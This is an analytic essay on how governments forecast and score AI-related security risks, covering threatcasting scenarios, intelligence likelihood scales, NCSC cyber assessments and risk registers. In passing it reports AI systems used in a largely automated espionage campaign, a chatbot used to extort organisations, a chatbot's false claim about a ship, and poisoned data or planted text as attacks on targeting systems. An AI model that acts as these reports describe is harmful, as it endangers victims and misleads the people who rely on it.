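Johnson also lists flags, which should make it easier to check whether a future is approaching. Some had already happened when the list was published. One is an election hack, for which he cites a news story from December 2016, and a worksheet gives the date of that year's US presidential election as a separate flag. Another is the hacking of Pokémon Go, a mobile game released the month before the workshop, so participants still drew partly on current events despite the ten-year horizon.

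A global recession did come in 2020, but a pandemic caused it. The European Union brought in a stricter privacy law in 2018 rather than abolishing its privacy laws. In 2017, the United States repealed its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. A flag is supposed to be irreversible, but regulators restored the rules in 2024, and a court struck them down in January 2025.

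The largest gap in the scenarios is failures without an attacker. An enemy causes the failure in all three of the futures that Johnson presents in detail, although the participants noted that false positives could badly disrupt large systems that lack "secondary checks". Johnson also warns about systems that act on data nobody has validated, and both the wrong label on the school in Minab and the chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship fit that warning.

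### Forecasts by Army War College students

Two reports from the US Army War College look further ahead, to the 2030s. General James Rainey, who then led the command responsible for planning the Army's future, set the question for both. Adams, Shuford and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, examine which uses of human-machine teams are likely to be feasible, militarily relevant and ethically acceptable through 2040. Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, ask how closer integration of people and machines will change warfare and what the Army must change in response. (The abbreviation stands for the Army's checklist of such changes, from doctrine and training to facilities and policy.)

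Each report was written by five students, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels, over about seven months as part of a master's degree. Both carry a disclaimer that the views are not necessarily official policy, and this holds even though a general was interested in the question. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that they were not experts in the subject.

The students interviewed specialists and read research and news reports. They also used the nominal group technique, in which people write down their judgements separately before the group discusses and ranks them. Adams and colleagues based their overall findings on 30 short reports by individual members. Frazier and colleagues used ChatGPT and other AI tools to suggest ideas and sources, which they say they checked.

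These reports make forecasts and give a likelihood for most of their findings. For example, Adams and colleagues consider it highly likely that people will stay in the loop through 2030 and that many important systems will have moved towards a human on the loop by 2040. Readers will be able to check the first forecast quite soon if somebody specifies which systems count.

The risks Adams and colleagues name include trusting machines too little or too much, biased software, poor protection of private data, and poisoned training data. They also think quantum computers will probably break widely used encryption between 2030 and 2035, which would expose messages between soldiers and their machines.

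Frazier and colleagues pay more attention to soldiers' feelings about machines. They consider it virtually certain that strong bonds will form, and discuss the worry that soldiers may then be reluctant to use a machine for its intended purpose, such as going first into danger. People working with a humanlike robot also tend to feel less responsible for the result, and may use the robot as an excuse when something goes wrong. A machine could also display or hide human traits to deceive people. Frazier and colleagues still conclude that the evidence of harm from such bonds is mostly anecdotal, and that monitoring and training could easily solve the problem. The solution seems unlikely to be that easy, given how long the Army has struggled to train Patriot crews to doubt their software.

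The two classes also seem to disagree about China. The 2023 students thought China would likely outpace the United States in AI by 2030, while the 2024 students thought the United States would likely hold the advantage in 2040. Both could be right if China takes the lead and then loses it, but more likely the two small groups read different sources, or the same sources a year apart. Anyone who sees only one of the reports will get a firmer impression than the evidence supports.

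### The Secure Tomorrow toolkit

CISA publishes a free set of exercises, called Secure Tomorrow, for the people who run infrastructure such as water and power systems. A utility or city can run the exercises without CISA's staff. CISA argues that because nobody can predict the future, planners should look for measures that would work in several possible futures.

The largest exercise, the scenario workshop, takes seven hours. Three groups each read a different story about the next three to seven years and agree on up to five measures that would help. In one story, a blogger in 2029 looks back on a decade of floods, droughts and failing pipes, during which a cyberattack on a water treatment plant forced a huge semiconductor factory to close. A group might propose that water treatment plants keep a way to run their pumps by hand.

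On the second day, half of each group takes the group's proposals to the other groups in turn, while the other half stays behind to judge visitors' ideas. The hosts and visitors discuss whether each proposal would work in the hosts' future and vote on whether it is an excellent fit, a partial fit or no fit. For example, hand-operated pumps might help in a future with drought and cyberattacks but not in one with a shortage of computer chips. The vote measures the participants' opinions, but it makes them test each idea outside the story that inspired it.

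CISA's *Secure Tomorrow Series Toolkit* also contains matrix games and cross-impact sessions. In a matrix game, a few players propose ways to deal with a series of incidents and trends, and argue over whether each proposal would work. One of these games, CISA's *Secure Tomorrow Series Alternate Futures* (2024), covers supply chains for communications technology and takes three hours. In a cross-impact session, 8 to 12 people consider how one change, such as progress in quantum computing, would affect different services that the country depends on. This can reveal dependencies that a story about a single victim would not show.

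Threat timelines are the quickest exercise, taking four to six players an hour to an hour and a half. In CISA's *Threat Timelines Facilitator Guide* (2023), the players choose a technology and invent news headlines about it from the next 5 to 20 years. Each player draws a playing card that sets the theme, with spades for privacy, hearts for data storage and diamonds for trust in society. A player who draws a club must name a person or group nobody has mentioned yet. If the technology is facial recognition, a player with a spade might write "Bank locks out identical twins" and place it in 2030. Finally, the players discuss which chain of headlines worries them most and add measures that could prevent it.

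Most of the toolkit is not about AI, although CISA planned to include unexpected group behaviour among AI systems in a later edition.

### Britain's five futures for AI

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 before the government's AI safety summit in 2023. It built each scenario from a different combination of answers to five uncertain questions: how capable AI would become, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

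In the first scenario, capable open-source systems act with little supervision and cause harm through both accidents and misuse. In the second, AI takes over enough work to cause unemployment and public anger. The third is a "Wild West" of many moderately capable systems, some designed for crime. In the fourth, a company releases a system so general that nobody can test it for every use. In the fifth, AI disappoints investors and changes much less than people expected.

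Including a future in which AI disappoints was a good idea, because readers who saw only futures with powerful AI would have been tempted to treat it as certain. Progress since 2023 has made this fifth future hard to believe, but that could not have been known when it was written. Five scenarios still cover only a small share of the possibilities. Even if each of the five uncertainties had only two possible answers, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Some of those make little sense, but a reader cannot tell which of the missing ones were rejected and which were never considered.

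### Which dangers get the stories

The stories and lists of risks in these documents can be sorted by how the danger arises:

| Type of danger | Told as a story | Listed as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| A state's or company's own team fails | Britain's system too general to test | Misplaced trust, biased software, attachment to machines, shifted blame |
| An enemy attacks the team | Milk orders, pain robots, Olympic routers | Poisoned data, broken encryption |
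| An attacker uses AI | Gill's robot army, Britain's "Wild West" | Convincing fakes, malware written with a chatbot |
| A crisis escalates | None | None |

The other British scenarios are mixed or about the economy. This is a small collection, and a different choice of documents would change the counts, but most of the stories here involve a malicious actor. Failures of a state's own team appear mainly as items in the War College lists, where they are much easier to forget than a story about a dirty bomb hidden behind a surge in milk orders. None of the stories is mainly about two sides misreading each other, and Gill's hosts start a war deliberately. Researchers have mostly studied escalation through wargames, including those with language models, and such games at least require a second side that responds.

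Threatcasting's instructions partly produce this pattern, because they have every group retell the event from the adversary's point of view and describe what the adversary wants. A group that wanted to write about an outdated database would have no adversary to describe. The instruction makes sense for an army, whose job is to deal with enemies, but it steers people away from the kind of failure that led to the strike on Minab. Organisers could easily fix this by asking one group in each workshop to write about a disaster in which everybody means well.

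### Drama and preparation

An advantage of dramatic stories is that busy people read them. The 2017 workshop led to more than ten stories about AI that spies on people and manipulates them, but Vanatta and Johnson did not think these would hold the attention of many senior leaders. They therefore wrote a four-page graphic novella in which AI gradually turns an Army captain into a traitor without his noticing. They say that leaders who would never open a technical report will read it and pass it on.

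The trouble is that the choice of story then depends on what appeals to generals. CISA faces a similar tension. Its guide to threat timelines tells organisers to avoid "hyperbolic dystopian or utopian visions" and to ask every player for at least one hopeful headline and one bad one, but it also asks for memorable headlines and says clickbait is fine. Finished sets do sometimes include happy futures. Manufacturing Works' *Download the CISA Secure Tomorrow Series toolkit* (2022) lists four scenarios from an earlier edition, including "A New Wave of Cooperation".

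Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to help people prepare, so it is unfair to judge them as predictions. Vanatta and Johnson quote Robert Gates, who as defence secretary told West Point cadets in 2011 that the United States had never correctly predicted its next war, even a year ahead. If the next war can't be predicted, it is better to prepare for several futures than for one. A psychologist at the 2016 workshop made a related point using the example of smoke detectors, which manufacturers deliberately make too sensitive because a missed fire can kill people, while a false alarm only annoys them.

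This reply is a good defence against the complaint that nobody ever attacked New York with refrigerators. It does not remove the need to think about likelihood, because preparation costs money. A measure is worth its cost if:

chance of the event × loss prevented > cost of the measure

If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million, it pays off when the chance of the event is above 0.2%. A scenario can help a planner estimate the loss and find the measure, but it does not show how likely the event is. Vanatta and Johnson describe threatcasting as a way to explore the future and not a "crystal ball", yet they also suggest that in 1935 it could have come closer than most methods to predicting Hiroshima. Nobody can test that claim, and it encourages readers to treat the scenarios as forecasts, which they are not meant to be.

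The estimate of likelihood matters least when a measure is cheap and useful in many futures, which is why CISA tests ideas against several stories. The milk story is very unlikely to come true, but it suggests a sensible rule, which is to always ship spare parts for safety equipment ahead of groceries. The rule would also help after a storm, a strike or an ordinary software fault, so a port could adopt it without deciding how likely terrorists are to hack refrigerators. An expensive measure that works against only one dramatic story needs much better evidence.

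If preparation is the aim, it should also be possible to check whether anyone prepared. Johnson gives the Army goals for 2020 and 2024, including promoting encryption for connected household devices, national cyber drills, and minimum levels of human backup for automated systems. In December 2020, a US law directed NIST to set security requirements for connected devices that federal agencies buy. This is close to the first goal, but Congress had been working on such a law since 2017 and might well have passed it without the workshop. To show that the exercise made a difference, the institute would need a record of who took on each goal, what they did, and whether they had already planned to do it.

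## How intelligence agencies reach and word a judgement

A scenario can show what might go wrong without showing how likely it is. Governments expect their intelligence agencies to estimate that likelihood, usually from patchy evidence, some of it from people whose jobs involve deception. The United States and Britain both have written rules for how analysts should reach and word a judgement. The American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British rules come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post created in 2005 whose team sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts across government, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

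### From a question to a published assessment

Suppose a minister wants to know whether hostile groups will soon be able to run cyberattacks without skilled people. Analysts first have to turn this into a question about whether a recognisable event will happen by a given date, and find out what decision depends on the answer. PHIA (2025) expects an assessment to state the customer's requirement, though analysts may also send a warning that nobody asked for.

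They then gather evidence, which in this case might include intercepted messages between hackers, reports from victims and tests of AI models. They also list what is missing and ask the collecting agencies to look for it.

Many services grade each item with a two-part code, using a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. A doubtful rumour from a usually reliable informant would get B4. The American standards call for a fuller description that covers the source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance of deception. For example, an AI company reporting that hackers used its model has excellent access to its own records but also a commercial interest in how the story sounds.

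Next, analysts compare explanations. If attacks have become more frequent, the hackers may be using AI agents, they may have hired more people, or the victims may have become better at noticing attacks. The most useful evidence fits only one explanation. Commands arriving several times a second all night would point to automation, while a rise in reported attacks fits all three explanations. Both countries ask for this comparison especially when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would do great harm.

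The draft should put the main judgement first and separate information, assumptions and judgements from one another. If the conclusion depends on AI progress not suddenly speeding up, the analyst should state that assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it is wrong. PHIA also asks for judgements that evidence could prove false, each with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe.

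Other agencies then challenge the draft. If they can't agree, analysts should inform the reader of significant differences under both sets of rules. This is better than a vague sentence that every agency can accept. An American analyst who suspects political pressure can complain to an ombuds, an independent official, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. ODNI also reviews finished reports against the standards.

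Finally, the government may publish a version that leaves out the secrets and therefore most of the evidence. When the British minister Pat McFadden presented an assessment of AI and cyber threats in 2025, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. Outsiders cannot check how the agencies graded their sources or how they argued, so they have to judge the published wording.

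### What "likely" means

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, meant a chance of about 65%, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

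Modern scales attach each expression to a range. The British figures are from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025):

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
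| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American ranges touch, so a chance of exactly 20% fits two of them. The British ranges have gaps, and an analyst who thinks the chance is 50% has no word for it. The bigger problem comes when the two countries share reports, because a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The two terms would probably give ministers quite different impressions of the same estimate.

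PHIA prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly do not rest on quantitative data. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief thinks even the American ranges draw distinctions that are too fine, and reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the framework. But five of the seven ranges are 10 to 25 percentage points wide, so they are not very precise. The same analyst reports that colleagues often write "likely" and "unlikely", which are terms from the scale. The main concern is that analysts may use an official term only in its everyday sense.

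### Why confidence is a separate statement

A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election might also give each a 50% chance of winning. A single good poll would change the estimate for the election, but no amount of research would change the estimate for the coin.

PHIA rates analytic confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the information available, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. If analysts give an event a 30% chance with low confidence, a minister should probably pay for more intelligence before making an expensive decision, if there is time. If their confidence is high, waiting may achieve nothing.

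The American rules forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them. In "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", a hurried reader may remember only "high" and "attack". Omitting the likelihood can also cause confusion. In an estimate on Iran, intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that the country would be unable to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* points out that this statement gives no likelihood. The agencies might have meant that they were almost sure of this, or that they had good sources for thinking it probable.

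According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required reviewers to check how analytic reports express uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Clearer wording might have shown readers how little evidence the agencies had, though it would not have made the estimate correct.

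### A judgement about automated cyberattacks

In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber threats, answered a question close to the minister's. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rates the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as "unlikely to 2027".

When the NCSC calls an event "unlikely", it means a chance of about 25% to 35% on the British scale. A company that reads the word as "we needn't plan for it" has misread the judgement.

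The event is less clear than the probability:

| Wording | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| "development" | Somebody uses such an attack on a real victim | Somebody builds a system that could do it |
| "fully automated, end-to-end" | AI also chooses the victim | A person chooses the victim and AI does the rest |
| "advanced" | As good as the best state hackers | Beyond what a novice could do |
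| "to 2027" | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2026 |

For the date, the narrow reading leaves more time. The next sentence in the assessment makes things worse by stating flatly that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". If full automation has a 30% chance, there is only about a 70% chance that skilled people will be needed, and the text should have said "likely". The published version also has no confidence rating, so readers can't tell whether the NCSC had strong evidence or was mostly extrapolating.

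To score the judgement, someone would have to define the event and set a deadline in advance. A reasonable version would be "By 31 December 2027, a government or a major security company will publicly report that an AI system broke into a well-defended network, with no human action between the choice of victim and the theft or damage." This would miss secret cases, but two people reading the news would agree on whether it had happened.

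A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Taking 30% as the middle of "unlikely":

if it does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

if it happens: (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25 whether or not the event happened. A bad score on one judgement proves little, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. If an agency made 20 separate "unlikely" judgements at that chance, about six of the events should occur. If 12 occurred, that would be strong evidence that the agency had set its probabilities too low, since even at a true chance of 35%, luck would produce 12 or more only about 2% of the time.

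So far the judgement has held up, at least on the narrow reading. In the espionage campaign of September 2025, people still picked the targets and approved the important steps. But the margin is shrinking. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a test with no planted flaw. Success on a test range doesn't show that the models could break into a defended company where people watch the alarms. Still, if "development" means building a system that could do the job, there is a decent argument that it has already happened.

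### The British assessments against events

An earlier edition, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. It judged it highly likely that AI would help attackers find the valuable items in stolen data. That judgement was sound, since the criminal who attacked at least 17 organisations in 2025 used Claude to sort stolen files.

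A table in the 2024 edition did less well. It rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack, and gave even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" in moving from one machine to others inside a network. That is hard to square with the espionage campaign, even though few of its break-ins succeeded. The NCSC did not define the levels or measure them as an uplift trial would, so nobody can say exactly how wrong the table was. (In its key, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift", which most readers would not guess.)

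In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC stated its main assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, and asked for it to be kept under review. In the 2025 edition, it dropped the table included in 2024 and warned instead that "technical surprise is likely". It also covered attacks on AI systems, which it had left out of the earlier edition.

Most of the key judgements of 2025 carry little risk of being wrong. They contain seven expressions of likelihood, and five are "almost certain" in one form or another. For example, AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. The NCSC also thought attackers were almost certainly doing this already, so the forecast could hardly be wrong. An agency can get an excellent Brier score with sentences like that while telling its readers very little. The American standards specifically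 warn analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The sentence on fully automated attacks is more useful than most of the others because it could turn out to be wrong.

The newest edition, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), appeared in November and looks ahead to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that one of the NCSC's current judgements is that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by then. In 2025 the NCSC had called it almost certain that AI would improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws. "Likely" expresses less confidence than "almost certain", but it is now attached to a stronger claim, about what attackers will do and not just what they will be able to do.

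News reports don't always preserve an assessment's careful wording. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in its headline but "is likely to" in its summary. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that the country "could be hit". On the yardstick, "likely" means 55% to 75%, whereas "will" implies 100% and "could" fits any probability above zero.

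Warnings have also become more urgent. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly warned that advanced AI was likely to raise cyber risk within months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

### The American assessments

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is much vaguer about AI. The AI section is about a page long and uses no terms from the agencies' own likelihood scale. It states that AI's impact on all industries will increase in the coming years, but it gives no measure, so nobody could score the prediction. The agencies also write that AI "has the potential" to influence cyber operations, although AI agents had already carried out most of a cyber operation the previous September. The separate section on cyber threats doesn't mention AI.

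The agencies can make definite predictions when they want to. The same document projects that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, a prediction readers can check. Its sections on other subjects use "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout, but the document doesn't explain these terms or give confidence levels.

The 2025 edition judged that China's armed forces probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. The 2026 edition has no such judgement, which fits the gap on disinformation that Defense One noticed. The National Interest (2026) rated the new edition's analysis of the cyber landscape highly, but complained that it hedges on specific operations that adversaries are running now. Some of that hedging may protect sources, but secrecy seems less likely to explain why the cyber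 section leaves out AI.

In its Homeland Threat Assessment for 2025, published in October 2024, the Department of Homeland Security expected attackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware and their deception of victims, MeriTalk reported. It also expected China and Russia to use AI in influence campaigns aimed at Americans. The forecast was right about the direction, but "incrementally" looks too mild for a year in which one criminal used a chatbot to extort a dozen or so organisations. The next edition leaked before publication, according to Raw Story's *Shock as leaked doc shows Trump's DHS considers Americans nation's 'main threat'* (2026), which describes that edition's focus on terrorism driven by economic grievances but not its content on AI.

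### Failures on the government's own side

None of these assessments describes a failure in a government's own human-machine team. The US annual assessment used information available up to 14 March 2026, two weeks after the strike on the school in Minab and three days after the New York Times reported that outdated American data was behind it. It discusses the war with Iran repeatedly, but not the strike. The most relevant passage is a general remark that military and intelligence uses of AI carry risks that need "careful human engineering", and that humans must keep control of the machines.

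The British assessment of 2025 uses the phrase "human-machine teaming", but to describe hackers who work with AI. It also warns that AI in Britain's own infrastructure gives attackers more to exploit, though that risk still requires an attacker. The Homeland Threat Assessment comes a little closer by warning that people have manipulated data used to train AI, which it calls a potential hazard of putting AI into critical systems. None of the assessments mentions an officer who trusts a correct system too little or an old database too much.

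These documents focus on adversaries. US law asks for a report on worldwide threats, and auditors and inspectors are supposed to deal with mistakes at home. But the agencies do sometimes assess how their own side's technology creates danger. The ODNI assessment warns that safer and more capable American satellites will probably push competitors towards new weapons, with new risks of escalation. It also judges that Chinese officials probably fear that a planned US missile shield would make Washington readier to use force. Analysts could also examine the dangers of American targeting software, for example by asking how China would have reacted if sailors had boarded its ship because of a chatbot's mistake. That question is part of the agencies' job because it concerns a foreign government's behaviour.

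### AI in the analyst's office

Analysts themselves increasingly use AI to write these assessments. The most detailed public study of this practice is *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint project of the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. It draws on workshops the two organisations held simultaneously in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024.

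The study examines the analyst's work stage by stage. AI can search for new material, translate it, put it in databases and draw charts. It can also help plan a report, apply the analytic standards to a draft, and check that the draft contains nothing its readers aren't cleared to see. A typical report rests on a few strong pieces of evidence that an analyst has collected by hand, so the analyst may miss a document that contradicts the argument. A language model can search far more material and might find it.

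In 2024 the agencies were cautious about generative AI, and managers had banned it or limited it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. They worried about its errors and the lack of clear legal guidance, and many doubted that it would help a trained expert much. SCSP thought these worries were well founded at the time but expected models to be far better within three years, which has turned out to be right. It recommended that agencies plan for models that keep improving, automate parts of the work, build teams that deliberately combine people and machines, and change training and incentives to suit.

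SCSP's advice on automation singles out the review process as a place with a lot of human redundancy, where agencies could probably save time. That advice deserves some care because, as with the target checks before the Minab strike, a review's value depends on whether the reviewer looks at the original evidence, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

### Tracing, disclosure and checking

Existing rules cover much of what AI requires. The American standards tell analysts to identify their sources and methods, and the British ones require a fully referenced copy of each assessment, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement. But a chatbot isn't really a source. It has no access to a Chinese ship or a hacker's plans, only to the text somebody gave it or the text it learned from. A reference that reads "AI summary" is therefore incomplete, and should cite the specific passage in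 the document behind the summary.

Poor tracing can also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each report supporting it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. One report raises the chance to 75%. Two independent reports raise it to 90%, which moves the judgement from "likely" to "highly likely" on the British scale. If the second report is a chatbot's summary of the first, the chance is still 75%, but a reader who can't see where the summary came from will count the first report twice.

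Disclosure is the weakest point in the current rules. PHIA tells analysts to record the methods they use, but says only that they "may" mention them in the assessment. An analyst could follow this guidance fully and still leave the minister unaware that a model drafted the key paragraph. Stating what the model did, for instance that it translated the intercepts and a linguist checked two of them, would be more useful than a blanket label such as "prepared with AI", which would help little because it would soon be on every assessment.

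The third safeguard is an independent check. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that analysts must evaluate AI results like any other source, and that agencies need to understand a model's training data, biases and ways of failing. It concedes that this conflicts with companies' wish to keep their methods secret, and expresses hope for new arrangements to share such information. Even full access might be of limited help, because knowing how a model was trained does not show whether it read a particular cargo list correctly, and someone still has to check the list.

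Random spot checks often miss unsupported claims. If a model writes a 200-sentence summary in which 4 sentences have no support in the documents, a reviewer who checks 20 sentences at random has only about a 35% chance of finding any of the four. The reviewer would do better to start from the key judgement and check every sentence it depends on, preferably before seeing the model's reasoning.

Scoring would also help managers judge whether AI makes judgements more accurate or only gets them finished sooner. An agency could assign some questions at random to analysts with AI and others to analysts without it, have both groups state a clear event, date and probability, and compare their Brier scores a year or two later. The comparison would need many questions, and the models would have changed by the time the results came in, but it would give managers better evidence than workshop opinions.

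## How risks are scored and systems analysed for hazards

Intelligence judgements mostly deal with one event at a time, but a government that can't guard against everything also has to compare cyberattacks with floods, and both with faults in its own software. Governments usually do this by scoring every risk on the same scale. Scoring only works for dangers that somebody has already noticed, so engineers also use hazard analysis, in which they go through a system step by step to find interactions between people and machines that could lead to harm.

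### Britain's National Risk Register

Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, is a good example of risk scoring. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. It covers 95 risks and scenarios, from heatwaves to attacks on satellites, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

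For each risk, the responsible department describes a reasonable worst case, which is the worst version that is still plausible. Without this rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Under the same guidance, departments should base each scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent.

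The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. For attacks, officials weigh the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine them into one percentage. The published method gives no formula for this step.

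Departments score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the results, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
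| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because the register deals with fairly rare events. The National Cyber Security Centre called fully automated cyberattacks "unlikely", which intelligence analysts use to mean a chance of about 25% to 35%. If the register listed these attacks, they would get the highest likelihood score.

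The choice of scenario can matter more than the score. In editions before 2023, the government based its pandemic scenario on a flu-like illness because it assumed that plans for flu would largely work for other airborne diseases. After Covid-19, it began to use more varied scenarios.

The 2025 edition has an entry for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, but none of its titles concerns British forces' own use of AI. (The government does keep some sensitive risks out of the public version.)

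### How bands can mislead

Suppose that one likelihood band ends at 5% and that one impact band covers 10 to 100 deaths. Risk A has a 4.9% chance of killing 90 people, and risk B has a 5.1% chance of killing 11. They get the same impact score, but B gets the higher likelihood score and so ranks above A. Their expected tolls are:

A: 0.049 × 90 = 4.41 deaths

B: 0.051 × 11 = 0.56 deaths

The risk with the lower score has an expected toll about eight times higher.

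The register's own bands have the same flaw. Within one box of its chart, likelihood can vary fivefold and deaths nearly fivefold, so the expected deaths from two risks in the same box can differ by a factor of about 24. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition put attacks on data centres, a water company and police systems in the same box, with a 5–25% chance and up to 200 deaths. A minister can't tell from the scores which of the three should get money first. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,100 people gets the same score for deaths as a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands.

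Wide bands can also hide the effect of AI. The government's guide warns that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. If that raised the chance of a particular attack from 6% to 24%, the attack would be four times as likely, but its likelihood score would still be 4.

The two time periods cause another mismatch. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3 for likelihood, while an accident with a 6% chance over five years scores 4. If the yearly risk of the attack stays the same, its chance over five years is:

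1 − 0.96^2.5 ≈ 9.7%

The attack is therefore more likely than the accident despite its lower score. The shorter period is reasonable because a five-year forecast of terrorists' plans would be mostly guesswork, but the government could still print a yearly rate beside each score.

A worst case can also draw attention away from a milder, more likely one. If a system fault has a 1% chance of killing 500 people and a 40% chance of killing 20, the expected death tolls are 5 and 8 respectively. The register allows extra scenarios for the same risk, which helps if someone includes the milder one.

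These flaws matter less for emergency planning, which is the register's main purpose. The government deliberately plans for consequences that many risks share. A hospital, for example, needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cuts the power. The register also shows uncertainty with lines around each risk's position on the chart. The flaws become a problem when someone uses the chart's boxes to divide up a budget.

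### Enemies who adapt and systems with no record

Another approach scores threat, vulnerability and consequence separately. With numbers, it becomes:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × harm if it succeeds

A defender can use the formula to see what could be changed, but treating its three factors as independent is misleading. Suppose an enemy is certain to attack a targeting cell with either decoys, which would work 40% of the time, or planted text, which would work 30% of the time. Either would cause 10 deaths if it worked. The enemy picks decoys, so the expected toll is 4 deaths.

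Better training for the image classifier cuts the decoys' success rate to 10%. If the enemy kept using decoys, the expected toll would fall from 4 deaths to 1. But the enemy switches to planted text, so the expected toll is 3, and the training has prevented one expected death instead of three. Adaptation can also help the defender, because an enemy who finds every method of attack difficult may give up.

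The formula works poorly for failures without an attacker. An assessor who takes "threat" to mean an enemy would put the chance of an attempted attack at zero for an outdated entry in a target database, such as the one for the school in Minab, so the calculated risk would also be zero.

New uses of AI also have no record from which to estimate how often they fail. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river measurements, but a language model that helps rank targets may have been in service for only a year, and in that time its supplier may have replaced it with a model that makes different mistakes.

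### Seventeen assessments without a level of risk

American agencies gave this lack of records as one reason for the gaps in their first assessments of AI. An executive order in October 2023 gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in each sector and suggest ways to reduce them. They were then supposed to repeat the assessment every year. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors, such as water and energy, and one subsector.

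For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Congress's auditors compared these assessments with six criteria that they had drawn from federal guidance:

| Criterion | Fully met by | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | 2 met it in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | 16 met it in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and impact |
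| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | 1 did not meet it |
| Match these measures to risks | 0 of 17 | 7 met it in part, 10 not at all |

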